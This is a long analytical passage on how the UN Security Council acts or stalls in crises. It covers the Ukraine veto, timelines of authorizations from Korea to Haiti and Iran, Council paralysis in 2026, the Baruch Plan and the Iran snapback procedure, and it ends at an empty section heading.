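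Supporters reply that Article 24 gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace, not sole responsibility. The International Court of Justice took up this point in 1962, after France and the Soviet Union had refused to pay for UN forces, including the one at Suez. The court advised that the cost of the Suez force was a legitimate UN expense. It said that "action" in Article 11 meant coercive or enforcement action, and that only the Council could require enforcement against an aggressor. The judges did not have to decide whether the Assembly could recommend force to willing states, because the Suez force was in Egypt with that country's consent.

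The Assembly came closest to recommending force in February 1951, when it found that China had committed aggression in Korea and called on states to keep assisting the UN's military action there. But that action already had a legal basis in the Council's 1950 recommendation and South Korea's right to defend itself, so the vote doesn't show what the Assembly could do alone.

The dispute made no practical difference in Ukraine. Ukraine was under armed attack, so Article 51 already allowed other states to help defend it without anyone's permission. Governments kept their troops out because they feared a war with Russia. Brazil voted to call the emergency session but urged members to be "exceedingly cautious" in the session, because it feared a direct confrontation between Russia and NATO. An Assembly recommendation would matter much more when a government massacres its own people, but the legal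 case for it is weakest in that case, because self-defence could not serve as a second justification.

### What moved without the Council

The United States, Britain and the European Union had been preparing sanctions before the invasion. On day 2 they and Canada announced that they would cut selected Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, and block Russia's central bank from using its foreign reserves. The restrictions on the central bank took effect on day 4, two days before the Assembly voted, and froze about $300 billion. The SWIFT ban took effect on day 16.

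Each of the 27 EU governments could have vetoed the EU's sanctions, yet they agreed within days. They could do so because Russia had no vote. But coalition sanctions bind only the countries that join them. Council sanctions under Article 41 would have bound every UN member, including China and India, which were instead free to buy more Russian oil and did so.

Weapons also arrived quickly. Britain had begun sending anti-tank missiles in January, based on the same warnings that Russia dismissed in the Council. On 26 February Germany dropped its policy of not sending weapons to war zones, and the next day the EU agreed for the first time to pay for arms deliveries. The US ambassador told the Council that $350 million in security assistance was on its way.

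Russia's veto of the draft resolution helped prevent the Council from taking measures that could have ended Ukraine's right of self-defence, so the legal basis for arming Ukraine remained. Both countries claimed self-defence under Article 51, and the Council could not decide between their claims.

International courts acted within three weeks. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court opened an investigation on day 6, after 39 states had asked him to. He didn't need a referral from the Council because Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Syria had not, so an investigation there required a referral, which Russia and China vetoed in 2014. The court still couldn't charge Russian leaders with the crime of aggression without a Council referral, because Russia isn't a member of the court. On day 20 the International Court of Justice voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its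 military operations. Russia ignored the order, and the Charter's remedy when a state defies the court's judgments is an appeal to the Security Council.

The Assembly could also act directly on matters it controls within the UN. On 7 April it suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council, whose members it elects.

### What the Council could agree on

Russia could block other members' drafts but could not get its own adopted. In March 2022 it submitted a draft on protecting civilians and allowing in aid that did not mention its responsibility for the war. Only Russia and China voted for it, and the other thirteen members abstained, according to UN Web TV's *Ukraine*. France and Mexico had planned to put a humanitarian draft to the Council but took it to the General Assembly instead, where 140 states voted for it.

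On day 71 the Council issued its first agreed statement on the invasion, which supported the Secretary-General's efforts to find a peaceful solution but did not use the words "war" or "invasion". On 30 September Russia vetoed a draft resolution from Albania and the United States that rejected its claimed annexation of four Ukrainian regions. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Gabon and India abstained (UN Security Council, 2022). The General Assembly condemned the annexations twelve days later.

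| Date | What the Assembly supported | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | Immediate Russian withdrawal | 141–5–35 |
| 24 March 2022 | Protection of civilians and access for aid | 140–5–38 |
| 12 October 2022 | Rejection of the annexations | 143–5–35 |
| 23 February 2023 | Withdrawal and a just peace | 141–7–32 |
| 24 February 2025 | Renewed demand for withdrawal | 93–18–65 |

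The majority held steady for a year. In February 2023 the Assembly repeated its day 6 demand that Russia withdraw, as UN News' *UN General Assembly calls for immediate end to war in Ukraine* reported. In February 2025 the United States, under a new administration, voted with Russia against the last text in the table.

Later that day the United States put its own short draft resolution to the Council. In it, the members mourned the loss of life, implored a swift end to the conflict and urged a lasting peace. European members proposed amendments recalling that Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Russia proposed one about the "root causes" of the crisis. Every amendment failed, either for lack of votes or because Russia vetoed it. France asked for more time to negotiate, but the Council voted down the request.

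The Council then adopted the text as resolution 2774 by ten votes to none, with Britain, Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia abstaining (UN Press, *With 10 Votes in Favour, 5 Abstentions, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2774*, 2025). Britain and France could have vetoed the resolution but held back, as they had since 1989. Panama's ambassador voted for it but said of the text that "its silence speaks more eloquently than its words".

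Resolution 2774 was the Council's second on the full-scale war, after the procedural one of February 2022, and its first to call for peace. The Council adopted it on day 1,096 of the war, once members had a text that required nothing of Russia. It contained no deadline, demand for withdrawal or penalty. Russia faced no pressure like the US threat to Syria in 2013 and made no concessions.

The war continued, and the Council seems to have adopted no further resolution on it by the autumn of 2026. It could still meet quickly, and in October 2026 Greece, which held the presidency, called an emergency meeting for the day after Ukraine requested one. Ukraine's ambassador, Andriy Melnyk, thanked Greece but said members should move "from discussions to resolutions", according to UA.News' *The UN Security Council will hold an emergency meeting*. At a meeting on 23 November, Russia ruled out reviving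 the deal that had let Ukraine export grain through the Black Sea, according to News' *Russia, Ukraine clash at UN over attacks on Black Sea shipping* (2026). The UN and Turkey brokered the deal in July 2022, and Russia left it a year later.

The journalist Ramesh Jaura argues in *A Council of Warnings in a World at War* (2026) that these meetings let Ukraine and smaller states challenge Russia on the record, which may matter in later diplomacy or trials. He also repeats the usual defence of the veto, that enforcing peace against a major power might widen a war. This is a strong reason to block military force against Russia, but a much weaker reason to block a statement that Russia should withdraw, since 141 states called for this in the General Assembly without widening the war.

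### Making a veto cost something

Russia's veto helped Liechtenstein win support for a proposal it had been working on before the war, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 April 2022 as resolution 76/262. The Assembly's president must now call a debate within ten working days of any veto. The resolution also invites the Council to report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate, and gives the state that cast it priority on the speakers' list. No separate debate is required if the Assembly is already holding an emergency special session on the same crisis. The rule goes further than the voluntary pledges some states have made to restrain the veto, because the debate is automatic, but the Assembly does not have to adopt anything at the end.

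The permanent members have kept casting vetoes, although supporters of the rule hope that having to explain each one to every UN member will discourage them. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea a month after the rule took effect, and defended their votes in the first debate in June. Russia went on vetoing aid deliveries to Syria, and the United States vetoed drafts on Gaza in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

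Some governments may have held back vetoes because they didn't want to defend them, and these cases would be hard to detect. But the rule can't be credited with the clearest case in which Russia gave ground. On 8 July 2022 Russia vetoed a one-year extension of aid deliveries to Syria, and four days later it let a six-month extension pass, before the Assembly had held its debate on the veto.

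## How many days does authorization take across different crises?

In June 1950 the Council recommended military help for South Korea two days after the North invaded. When Haiti's government asked for a foreign armed force in October 2022, the Council took 360 days to authorize one. Among the seven crises compared below in which the Council authorized action, the median wait was 37 days. The median is a poor forecast for the next crisis because it leaves out the many conflicts in which the Council authorizes nothing.

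### The wait for a first meeting

Researchers have dealt with this problem best at the first step, when a conflict enters the Council's agenda. Binder and Golub, two political scientists at the University of Reading, listed 145 civil conflicts fought between 1990 and the end of 2016. Many had died down and flared up again, so the two divided the conflicts into 276 episodes. They timed each episode from the point when the fighting began killing at least 25 people a year, or from 1 January 1990 if the war was left over from the Cold War, until the Council held a formal meeting on the conflict. Closed consultations did not count.

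Just under 30 per cent of the episodes reached the Council's agenda. The average wait was just over three years, but the Council took up Libya in 2011 within six days and did not discuss Uganda's civil war until more than ten years after the fighting began. The three-year average is too low because conflicts still off the agenda when the study ended are counted as if the Council had taken them up on the last day.

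Doctors face the same difficulty when they follow 100 patients for five years and 70 are still alive at the end. If they averaged the survival times of only the 30 who died, the disease would look much deadlier than it is. They use survival analysis instead, which counts all 100 patients for as long as each is observed. In this study, the "patient" is a conflict episode and the "death" is its first Council meeting. An episode left the calculation early if the fighting stopped or fell below the threshold.

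Survival analysis estimates a hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that a conflict reaches the agenda on a given day if it hasn't done so already. Binder and Golub used a common version called the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard on day t, x is a feature of the conflict, and β is the strength of that feature's effect. Where a permanent member bordered the country at war, β was −1.621, and e^(−1.621) is about 0.2. So if an otherwise similar conflict had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the agenda on a given day, a conflict bordering a permanent member had about a 1 in 5,000 chance.

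| Feature of the conflict | Change in the hazard rate |
|---|---|
| A permanent member borders the country | 80% lower |
| Two or more permanent members are its allies | About 70% lower |
| Permanent members supply many more arms | 89% lower |
| 212 more civilians die in a year | 67% higher |
| 256,000 more refugees leave | No clear change for some weeks, then 37–58% higher after a year |
| Four or more elected members are its allies | 214% higher |
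| An elected member borders the country | 40% lower |
| Elected members' general views differ more | About 35% lower |

The effects in the rows come from several models, so they can't simply be added up. Each increase in arms, deaths, refugees or disagreement is one standard deviation, a measure of how much cases typically vary.

The permanent members have no veto over the agenda, yet their interests slowed it more than any other factor in the study except elected members' trade. Permanent members can offer elected members favours or threaten them, and elected members may see little point in a debate if they expect a veto to follow. Elected members also had influence of their own, speeding up discussion of their allies' wars and slowing discussion of wars next door, as India has done over Sri Lanka and Kashmir. The finding about neighbours is weaker than the rest because it lost statistical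 significance in some of the study's checks.

Civilian deaths brought conflicts to the Council sooner, while total battle deaths made no detectable difference. In one model, disagreement among the permanent members cut the hazard rate by between 33 and 60 per cent during the first eighteen days and had no effect after that. Those eighteen days would be much of an emergency that lasts only a few weeks.

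These results cover civil conflicts only, and the threshold of 25 deaths includes many small insurgencies that few people would expect the Council to discuss. International Peace Institute's *A New Study on the UN Security Council and Civil Wars* (2010) counts only civil wars with more than 500 battle deaths in a single year, of which there were 44 between 1989 and 2006. The Council adopted 617 resolutions on 27 of them (61 per cent) and none on the other 17. Asia and the Americas had more than 40 per cent of the wars, but 88 per cent of the Council's demands to warring parties went to parties in Africa and Europe. Part of the gap may have a harmless explanation, since some wars have little effect abroad and regional organisations handle others.

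### From the agenda to a vote

The American political scientists Susan Allen and Amy Yuen have studied the next step, in which members bargain over matters already on the agenda. They argued in 2014 that when permanent members' interests diverge more, they agree on vaguer peacekeeping mandates and review them more often. Disagreement may therefore make resolutions vaguer instead of delaying them. For example, Russia and the United States both voted for the Council's 2013 resolution on Syria's chemical weapons, then explained its paragraph on punishment differently.

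A bargain also depends on what each side can do without it. Erik Voeten, another political scientist, argued in 2001 that a state able to act alone has an advantage in the Council, because the others may prefer a resolution that gives them some control over what it does. Russia was one of those other states in September 2013, when a US attack on Syria looked possible.

For *Time to React* (2017), Heidi Hardt collected data on how fast the African Union, the European Union, the Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe responded to crises, and interviewed 50 ambassadors. Hardt found that money and military capability could strengthen a peace operation, but how quickly one was set up depended on the unspoken rules and personal networks among the ambassadors on each organisation's security committee.

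Her explanation probably applies only partly to the Council. Ambassadors who trust one another can find out more quickly in closed consultations whether an objection is firm. But none of the four organisations gives five members a permanent veto that the rest lack, and friendship between ambassadors would not have changed Russia's interest in keeping Assad in power.

### From the vote to the first arrival

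After the failures of the 1990s, a UN panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi proposed in 2000 that the UN be able to deploy a traditional peacekeeping force within 30 days of a resolution and a complex mission within 90. The UN has seldom met these targets, because it still depends on member states for all its troops.

In *Only as Fast as Its Troop Contributors* (2021), Magnus Lundgren, Kseniya Oksamytna and Katharina Coleman found that governments sent soldiers sooner if they stood to gain from UN payments, if the conflict could spread to them, or if they wanted more international standing. Governments moved more slowly if domestic institutions, such as a parliament, could hold them back. A UN deployment thus depends on many national decisions that the Council does not control. Troop suppliers may also have influence before the Council votes. In *Where do Peacekeepers go?* (2023),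 Kroeker argues that the interests of states outside the Council affect where peacekeepers end up.

### Twelve crises from day 0

The table shows the number of days from the event that started each crisis. The Council's 1950 recommendation on Korea counts as an authorization, and "arrival" means the arrival of the first people, not the whole force. Resolution numbers are in brackets.

| Crisis and day 0 | First meeting | First resolution | Authorization | Arrival |
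|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: North invades South, 25 June 1950 | 0 | 0 (82) | 2 (83) | 6 |
| Kuwait: Iraq invades, 2 August 1990 | 0 | 0 (660) | 119 (678) | Troops already in the region |
| Rwanda: attack on the president's plane, 6 April 1994 | 1 | 15 (912) | 41 (918), 77 (929) | French on 77; most UN troops after 110 |
| East Timor: result of independence vote, 4 September 1999 | 7 (open debate) | 11 (1264) | 11 (1264) | 16 |
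| United States: terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | 1 | 1 (1368) | Not sought for the war in Afghanistan | – |
| Ituri, Congo: Ugandan troops leave Bunia, about 6 May 2003 | 10 | 24 (1484) | 24 (1484) | 31 |
| Syria, the war: protests begin, 15 March 2011 | 43 | 396 (2042) | None to protect civilians | Unarmed observers only |
| Syria, chemical weapons: Ghouta attack, 21 August 2013 | 0 (closed) | 37 (2118) | 37 (2118) | 41 |
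| COVID-19: health agency declares a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 29 (closed) | 112 (2532) | Not sought | – |
| Ukraine: Russia invades, 24 February 2022 | 0 | 3 (2623, procedural) | None | – |
| Haiti: government asks for a force, 7 October 2022 | 10 | 14 (2653) | 360 (2699) | 627 |
| Iran: US and Israeli strikes, 28 February 2026 | 0 | 11 (2817) | None; veto on 38 | – |

The Council met on day 0 or day 1 in seven of the twelve crises. In those seven, authorization came on day 2, 37, 41 or 119, or did not come at all. An early meeting is therefore almost no help in predicting when members will agree to act.

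### Why no average is safe

For the seven crises with an authorization, the mean wait is 85 days if Rwanda counts as 41 days. Without Haiti, the mean drops to 39 days. Adding the Syrian war, Ukraine and Iran, where permanent members prevented any coercive or protective measure, raises the median from 37 to 80 days. The mean for all ten crises cannot be calculated because three of the waits have no end.

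The choice of day 0 matters just as much. If Haiti's crisis starts with the murder of President Jovenel Moïse on 7 July 2021, the wait is 817 days. If COVID-19 starts on 30 January 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency, the Council's resolution comes on day 153 instead of day 112. For Ituri, any day in early May is defensible because Ugandan soldiers left in stages. A critic of the Council would choose the earliest date, and a defender would choose the date of the formal request for help.

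The table's biggest bias comes from which crises it includes. Every crisis in it got a meeting within 43 days, whereas more than 70 per cent of the episodes that Binder and Golub studied never got one. People remember the crises that reached the Council, so a table of famous cases leaves out most of the neglected ones. The table also mixes very different tasks. The Council could vote quickly for a general statement after 11 September, but permitting foreign soldiers to fight is much harder to agree on.

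### Permanent members who agree, or stay away

The Council could act on Korea because the Soviet Union was boycotting it in protest at Taiwan's government still holding China's seat. The Council met on the afternoon of Sunday 25 June and demanded that North Korea withdraw. Two days later it voted seven to one to recommend that UN members help the South repel the attack. Yugoslavia voted against, and Egypt and India did not take part in the vote.

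The Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened in August 1990, adopting resolution 660 by 14 votes to none, with Yemen not taking part. All the permanent members were present. The Soviet Union had long sold arms to Iraq, but it was improving its relations with Washington and voted in favor. Four days later, the Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq.

The members agreed even more easily in September 2001, when the victim was a permanent member. They unanimously adopted resolution 1368 the day after the attacks. It recognized the right of self-defence but did not authorize force, and the United States and Britain relied on self-defence when they began bombing Afghanistan on day 26. The Council took only 17 days to adopt resolution 1373, which ordered all UN members to criminalize the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets.

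The Council took 112 days to adopt a resolution on COVID-19, even though the crisis involved no army to repel or government to punish. On 23 March 2020, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide ceasefire so that health workers could reach people in war zones. The Council first discussed the pandemic on 9 April, behind closed doors, at the request of nine elected members. France and Tunisia drafted a resolution supporting the ceasefire, and almost everyone accepted its purpose. But China wanted the text to mention the WHO, and the United States, which accused the WHO of favouring China, refused.

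The members resolved the impasse by referring to a General Assembly resolution that mentioned the WHO. On 1 July they unanimously demanded a ceasefire in the conflicts on the Council's agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. By then Guterres's appeal was 100 days old, and most of the fighting had continued. The subject of health does not explain the delay, because in 2014 the Council had adopted a resolution on Ebola in West Africa with the support of both the United States and China. That took 41 days from the WHO's declaration of an emergency, compared with 153 for COVID-19.

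### A state with troops ready

Security Council agreement brings help quickly only if a country is ready to send forces. In 1950 the United States had four divisions in Japan. President Truman sent air and naval forces to help South Korea some hours before the Council recommended that UN members do so, and the first US ground troops flew in on 1 July, four days after the recommendation.

East Timor had the same advantage. Indonesia had invaded East Timor in 1975 and agreed in 1999 to a UN-run vote on the territory's future. On 4 September the UN announced that 78.5 per cent of voters had chosen independence. Militias backed by parts of the Indonesian army then burned towns and drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. Australia, the nearest large military power, had put a second brigade on higher readiness earlier that year. It offered to lead a multinational force, and its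 troops landed five days after the Council authorized the force.

France played this part in Ituri, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Ethnic militias fought over the town of Bunia after Ugandan troops left. The UN had about 700 Uruguayan soldiers there, who could protect people near their bases but not stop the killing. On 15 May Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked the Council to authorize a stronger temporary force. France was willing to lead one if it had Chapter VII powers, a short deadline and the support of governments in the region. The Council unanimously authorized the force 15 days later, on 30 May, and French soldiers reached Bunia seven days after that. They handed over to a larger UN force that September.

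Haiti had most of the advantages of the fast cases, but no state was ready to lead a mission. Its government had asked for help, and no permanent member vetoed the mission. Gangs had blocked the main fuel terminal in the capital, and Guterres urged states to send a rapid action force. The Council imposed sanctions on gang leaders within two weeks of the request. The United States supported a mission, but neither it nor Canada would lead one. Kenya offered to lead on 29 July 2023, 295 days after the request. The Council authorized the mission 65 days later, by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. More than four-fifths of the 360-day wait passed before any state agreed to lead.

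The delay continued after the vote because Kenya's High Court ruled in January 2024 that the government could not lawfully send its police without an agreement with Haiti. The mission also depended on voluntary payments. The first Kenyans landed on 25 June 2024, 267 days after the authorization. The gap was four days for Korea, five for East Timor, seven for Ituri and four for the chemical weapons inspectors in Syria. All four deployments were faster than the UN's 30-day target, but in each case a state or, in Syria, another organisation sent people it already had rather than UN peacekeeping battalions.

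The mission to Haiti never came near its planned strength of 2,500. In September 2025 the Council voted to replace it with a larger force.

### Consent, sometimes under pressure

Host governments agreed to the missions in East Timor, Ituri and Haiti, and Syria accepted the inspectors. Consent removes the objection China and Russia raise most often, that outsiders are violating a state's sovereignty. It also means the troops don't have to fight their way in.

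Governments seldom consent to foreign troops entirely freely. As the violence in East Timor spread, Washington cut its military ties with Indonesia, and international lenders threatened to withhold money from the country, which was still recovering from a financial crisis. The leaders of many Pacific states were meeting in New Zealand that week and could press Indonesia together. The Council sent five ambassadors to Jakarta and then to Dili, East Timor's ruined capital. On 12 September President B. J. Habibie agreed to admit foreign troops, and the Council authorized them three days later. Most of the eleven days before authorization were therefore spent getting Indonesia's consent, and very few on drafting.

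Shamala Kandiah Thompson, who directs Security Council Report, told Council members in August 2026 that they had typically gone on up to five visiting missions a year before 2020 but only four in the past six years (Gungor 2026). She also asked future secretaries-general to give the Council concrete options for action when a crisis is approaching.

There are too few cases to neatly separate the effects of agreement, troops and consent. A permanent member will more readily accept a mission that the host wants, and a lead state will more readily volunteer if it expects an uncontested vote. Haiti is the closest to a test case, and it suggests that consent achieves little without a willing lead state, as Rwanda suggests of the absence of a veto.

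### The Council in 2026

The Council can still meet within hours. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel struck Iran, Iran fired missiles and drones at targets across the region, and the Council met that evening. *UN Security Council split as US and Israel defend Iran strikes* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) reports that Russia and China requested the meeting, with support from Bahrain, Colombia and France. The United States called its strikes lawful, Iran claimed self-defence for its retaliation, and the members reached no agreement.

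On 11 March, day 11, the Council adopted resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on six Gulf states and Jordan and demanded an end to them. Bahrain drafted the resolution, and China and Russia abstained. Russia also proposed a text calling for a ceasefire by all sides, which failed with four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions (The Online Citizen, *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan*, 2026).

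Bahrain then proposed a resolution on the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the Gulf's oil is shipped. It would have encouraged states to coordinate defensive measures there, including naval escorts for merchant ships. On 7 April, day 38, eleven members voted for it, Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and China and Russia vetoed it. China and Russia objected that states might read it as permission to use force without clear limits, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). They also said it ignored the US and Israeli attacks that had started the crisis.

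A second draft, from Bahrain and the United States, dealt with clearing mines from the strait. It was ready for a vote in early May and reportedly had 138 co-sponsors, but nobody called the vote because China and Russia would probably have blocked it. The official count excludes hidden vetoes like this one, so it still shows one veto for the first half of 2026.

The Council's general record shows the same pattern. It adopted 14 resolutions between January and June, eight of them unanimously, compared with 84 per cent in the ten years to 2023. Its total of 44 in 2025 was the lowest since 1991. The Gaza ceasefire, which reduced the number of meetings, and the closure of several missions explain some of the decline in activity. But Security Council Report also found that nobody had put a draft on Ukraine, Sudan or Myanmar to a vote in those six months, and it linked this to the high risk of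 a veto. Members had also abandoned five draft presidential statements, some after weeks of negotiation.

The Council has even struggled to appoint chairs for the committees that run its sanctions. Elected members usually hold these posts, but all fifteen members must approve the list of chairs, which they treat as a package. The permanent members received the proposed list for 2026 by October 2025 but did not answer until late December. The United States objected to Colombia as chair of the Haiti committee, and Colombia gave way, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). China and Russia then refused to accept any chair for the committee on Iran, which they say no longer exists. Colombia suggested appointing that chair separately, but China and Russia disliked the plan because it would have required the committee to meet.

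By August this delay was the longest since records of the chairs began in 1979. The five incoming members joined the ten elected ones in a public protest (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). Each month's president has meanwhile carried out the committees' urgent work, such as handling requests for exemptions from sanctions. The committees have had no expert briefings between published reports, and some members apparently prefer this because a smoothly running system would reduce the pressure to settle the dispute. New sanctions in an emergency would need a committee to decide whom they cover, so the dispute could slow the response to a crisis unrelated to Iran. It also kept members from adopting December's programme of work on 1 December, according to allAfrica's *How Liberia Plans to Steer the Choice of the Next UN Secretary-General*.

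The Council has also not agreed on the next Secretary-General. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the General Assembly appoints his successor on the Council's recommendation. The Council held its first informal secret ballot on 30 July and its tenth on 30 November. In the tenth, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, had eleven votes of encouragement and four against, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, including one from a permanent member, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. All eight candidates had at least one permanent member against them.

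The ballots are secret, but *Совбез ООН зашел в тупик* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, names the United States and Russia as Grynspan's opponents. It reports that Washington thinks she is too left-wing and Moscow thinks she is too close to the West. The delay was not yet a record in early December, since the Council recommended Kurt Waldheim on 21 December 1971, less than two weeks before he took office. But US ambassador Mike Waltz said members might have to make contingency plans, and some diplomats expected a senior UN official to act as caretaker.

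A vacancy in the Secretary-General's post would matter in a sudden crisis, when the Council may need someone to raise the alarm and find troops. Annan's request on Ituri led to a vote in 15 days, but a caretaker would probably have less influence with governments that could send troops. Five elected members also leave the Council on 31 December, so without an agreement by then, their successors will have to join the negotiations over the next Secretary-General.

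## Can the Council commit itself before a crisis?

Security Council members lose most of their time deciding whether to act and then finding someone to carry out the decision. Since 1945 governments have tried to settle both in advance. They have proposed abolishing the veto for certain offences, earmarked troops for the UN, promised not to veto action against mass atrocities, and written a "snapback" rule that restores sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. Only snapback has produced a binding measure on schedule, restoring UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025, 30 days after France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice. Russia and China refuse to recognize those sanctions and have blocked the bodies that should monitor them.

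### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Council's members and Canada. On 14 June the US delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous atomic plants and license and inspect the rest. A treaty would define violations and their punishments. Baruch demanded that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", as Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, reported home in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. Baruch said he was concerned with the veto only on this subject.

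Baruch took the technical part from a report that Dean Acheson, a senior US diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, had overseen that spring. Their report relied on warning and left out punishment. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that wanted bombs would have to seize a plant openly, which would give the others time to prepare. Baruch thought warning was too weak unless punishment was certain to follow.

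The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should give something up first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would have reduced its stock of bombs only as each stage of control came into operation, while the Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted a ban before any serious talks. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected Baruch's plan on 24 July. Under the plan, the authority would not have answered to the Security Council and would have decided by majority vote, with most of the votes on the American side, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021).

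Time's *Faces to the Sun* reports that many delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Baruch still insisted in October that the United States would sign no atomic agreement that kept the veto. A compromise might not have saved the plan, because Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable (University of Maryland's Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*). At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with Poland and the Soviet Union abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council draft approving the commission's proposals.

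Removing the veto over punishment would probably have achieved less than Baruch hoped, since no voting rule could have made it safe to punish a great power. The case for keeping the veto out of routine inspection was stronger. New Zealand's government argued in 1947 that no system of control could be effective if it needed the Council's "positive assent" at every point, according to a record at the National Library of New Zealand. States later accepted this for inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends out inspectors without asking the Council, and no state has a veto on its board. The veto applies again if the board reports a violation to the Council.

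### How snapback reverses the veto

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, four of which imposed sanctions. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit the programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The Council unanimously endorsed this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in resolution 2231.

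Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, and they expected Russia or China to veto new ones. The negotiators therefore wrote a procedure with these steps, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025):

1. A state in the deal complains to the participants' Joint Commission. The commission, ministers and an advisory board have up to 35 days to settle the matter.
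2. If they fail, the state notifies the Council that it believes Iran is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. One state's notice is enough.
3. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
4. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution within 30 days of the notice, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

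If Russia wanted the sanctions on Iran to stay off and France wanted them back, France would normally have to propose a draft restoring them, and Russia would veto it. Under resolution 2231, the Council instead votes on a draft that keeps the sanctions off, which France can veto. The sanctions would then return even if the other fourteen members voted for the draft. They would also return if the draft got fewer than nine votes. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto" (Sievers and Daws, 2020, *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*).

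Russia and China could have vetoed resolution 2231 in 2015 but voted for it, probably because the United States would not have accepted the deal without snapback. In effect, they consented to future sanctions ten years early. In the 2013 resolution on Syria's chemical weapons, by contrast, Russia agreed only to a promise of unnamed measures, and it vetoed the measures when they were proposed.

Resolution 2231 also let the Council approve some nuclear sales to Iran without a vote. If the Joint Commission recommended approving a sale, the approval took effect after five working days unless the Council adopted a resolution to reject it (Sievers and Daws (2016), in *Security Council establishes a mechanism for tasks related to the Iran JCPOA*).

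Snapback can restore only measures that the Council has already written, and a snapback clause in an AI agreement would have the same limit. Members have also limited snapback to sanctions. They are much more wary of automatic permission to use force, partly because of Iraq. In 2003 the United States and Britain argued that Iraq's failure to disarm had revived the Council's 1990 authorization to use force against it. France, Russia and China rejected the argument, but the invasion went ahead.

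### From notice to sanctions in 30 days

The United States was the first to try snapback. It had left the JCPOA in 2018, but in August 2020 it notified the Council that Iran was in breach. In a legal note circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution gave it a fixed right to start the process, which leaving a political arrangement could not alter. Thirteen of the other fourteen members objected, the president took no action, and almost no government treated the sanctions as restored. Nobody had the job of deciding whether a notice was valid, so the "automatic" rule still depended on other states accepting that the state using it was entitled to do so.

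France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, began the dispute procedure in January 2020 and then suspended it to leave room for talks. By August 2025 they calculated that Iran had over 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than 40 times the agreed limit. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had stopped cooperating with the IAEA. The three governments offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. When Iran did not accept, they gave notice.

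| Date in 2025 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | 0 | The three governments notify the Council |
| 2 September | 5 | China, Iran and Russia reject the notice in a joint letter |
| 19 September | 22 | A draft to keep the sanctions lifted fails, 4–9–2 |
| 26 September | 29 | A draft to extend the deal's term by six months fails, 4–9–2 |
| 27 September | 30 | Sanctions return at 8 p.m. in New York |

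France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave the notice together, but each was "acting individually", according to Iran Watch's *E3 Foreign Ministers' Notification* (2025). This would probably have kept the notice valid if someone had successfully challenged the standing of one of the three.

South Korea, which held the presidency, submitted the draft of 19 September. Mishra (2025) reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it. It fell five votes short, so the result did not depend on a veto. The nine members who voted against it would have been enough to pass an ordinary draft imposing sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed that draft.

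China and Russia wrote the second draft. Russia's first version would have barred the Council from considering Iran's compliance during the extension, which would have disabled snapback. The sponsors removed that clause, but the text still required no concessions from Iran. Russia argued that Iran had shown flexibility by signing an inspection agreement with the IAEA on 9 September. France replied that Iran still would not disclose the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium (UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*).

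Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, six years before the notice that started the 30-day period. Governments had to decide in 2025 because Russia would take over the Council presidency on 1 October and snapback would expire on 18 October. A rule can fix the time between notice and sanctions, but governments still have to decide to give notice, and in this case they kept hoping for a negotiated deal.

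### Two readings of resolution 2231

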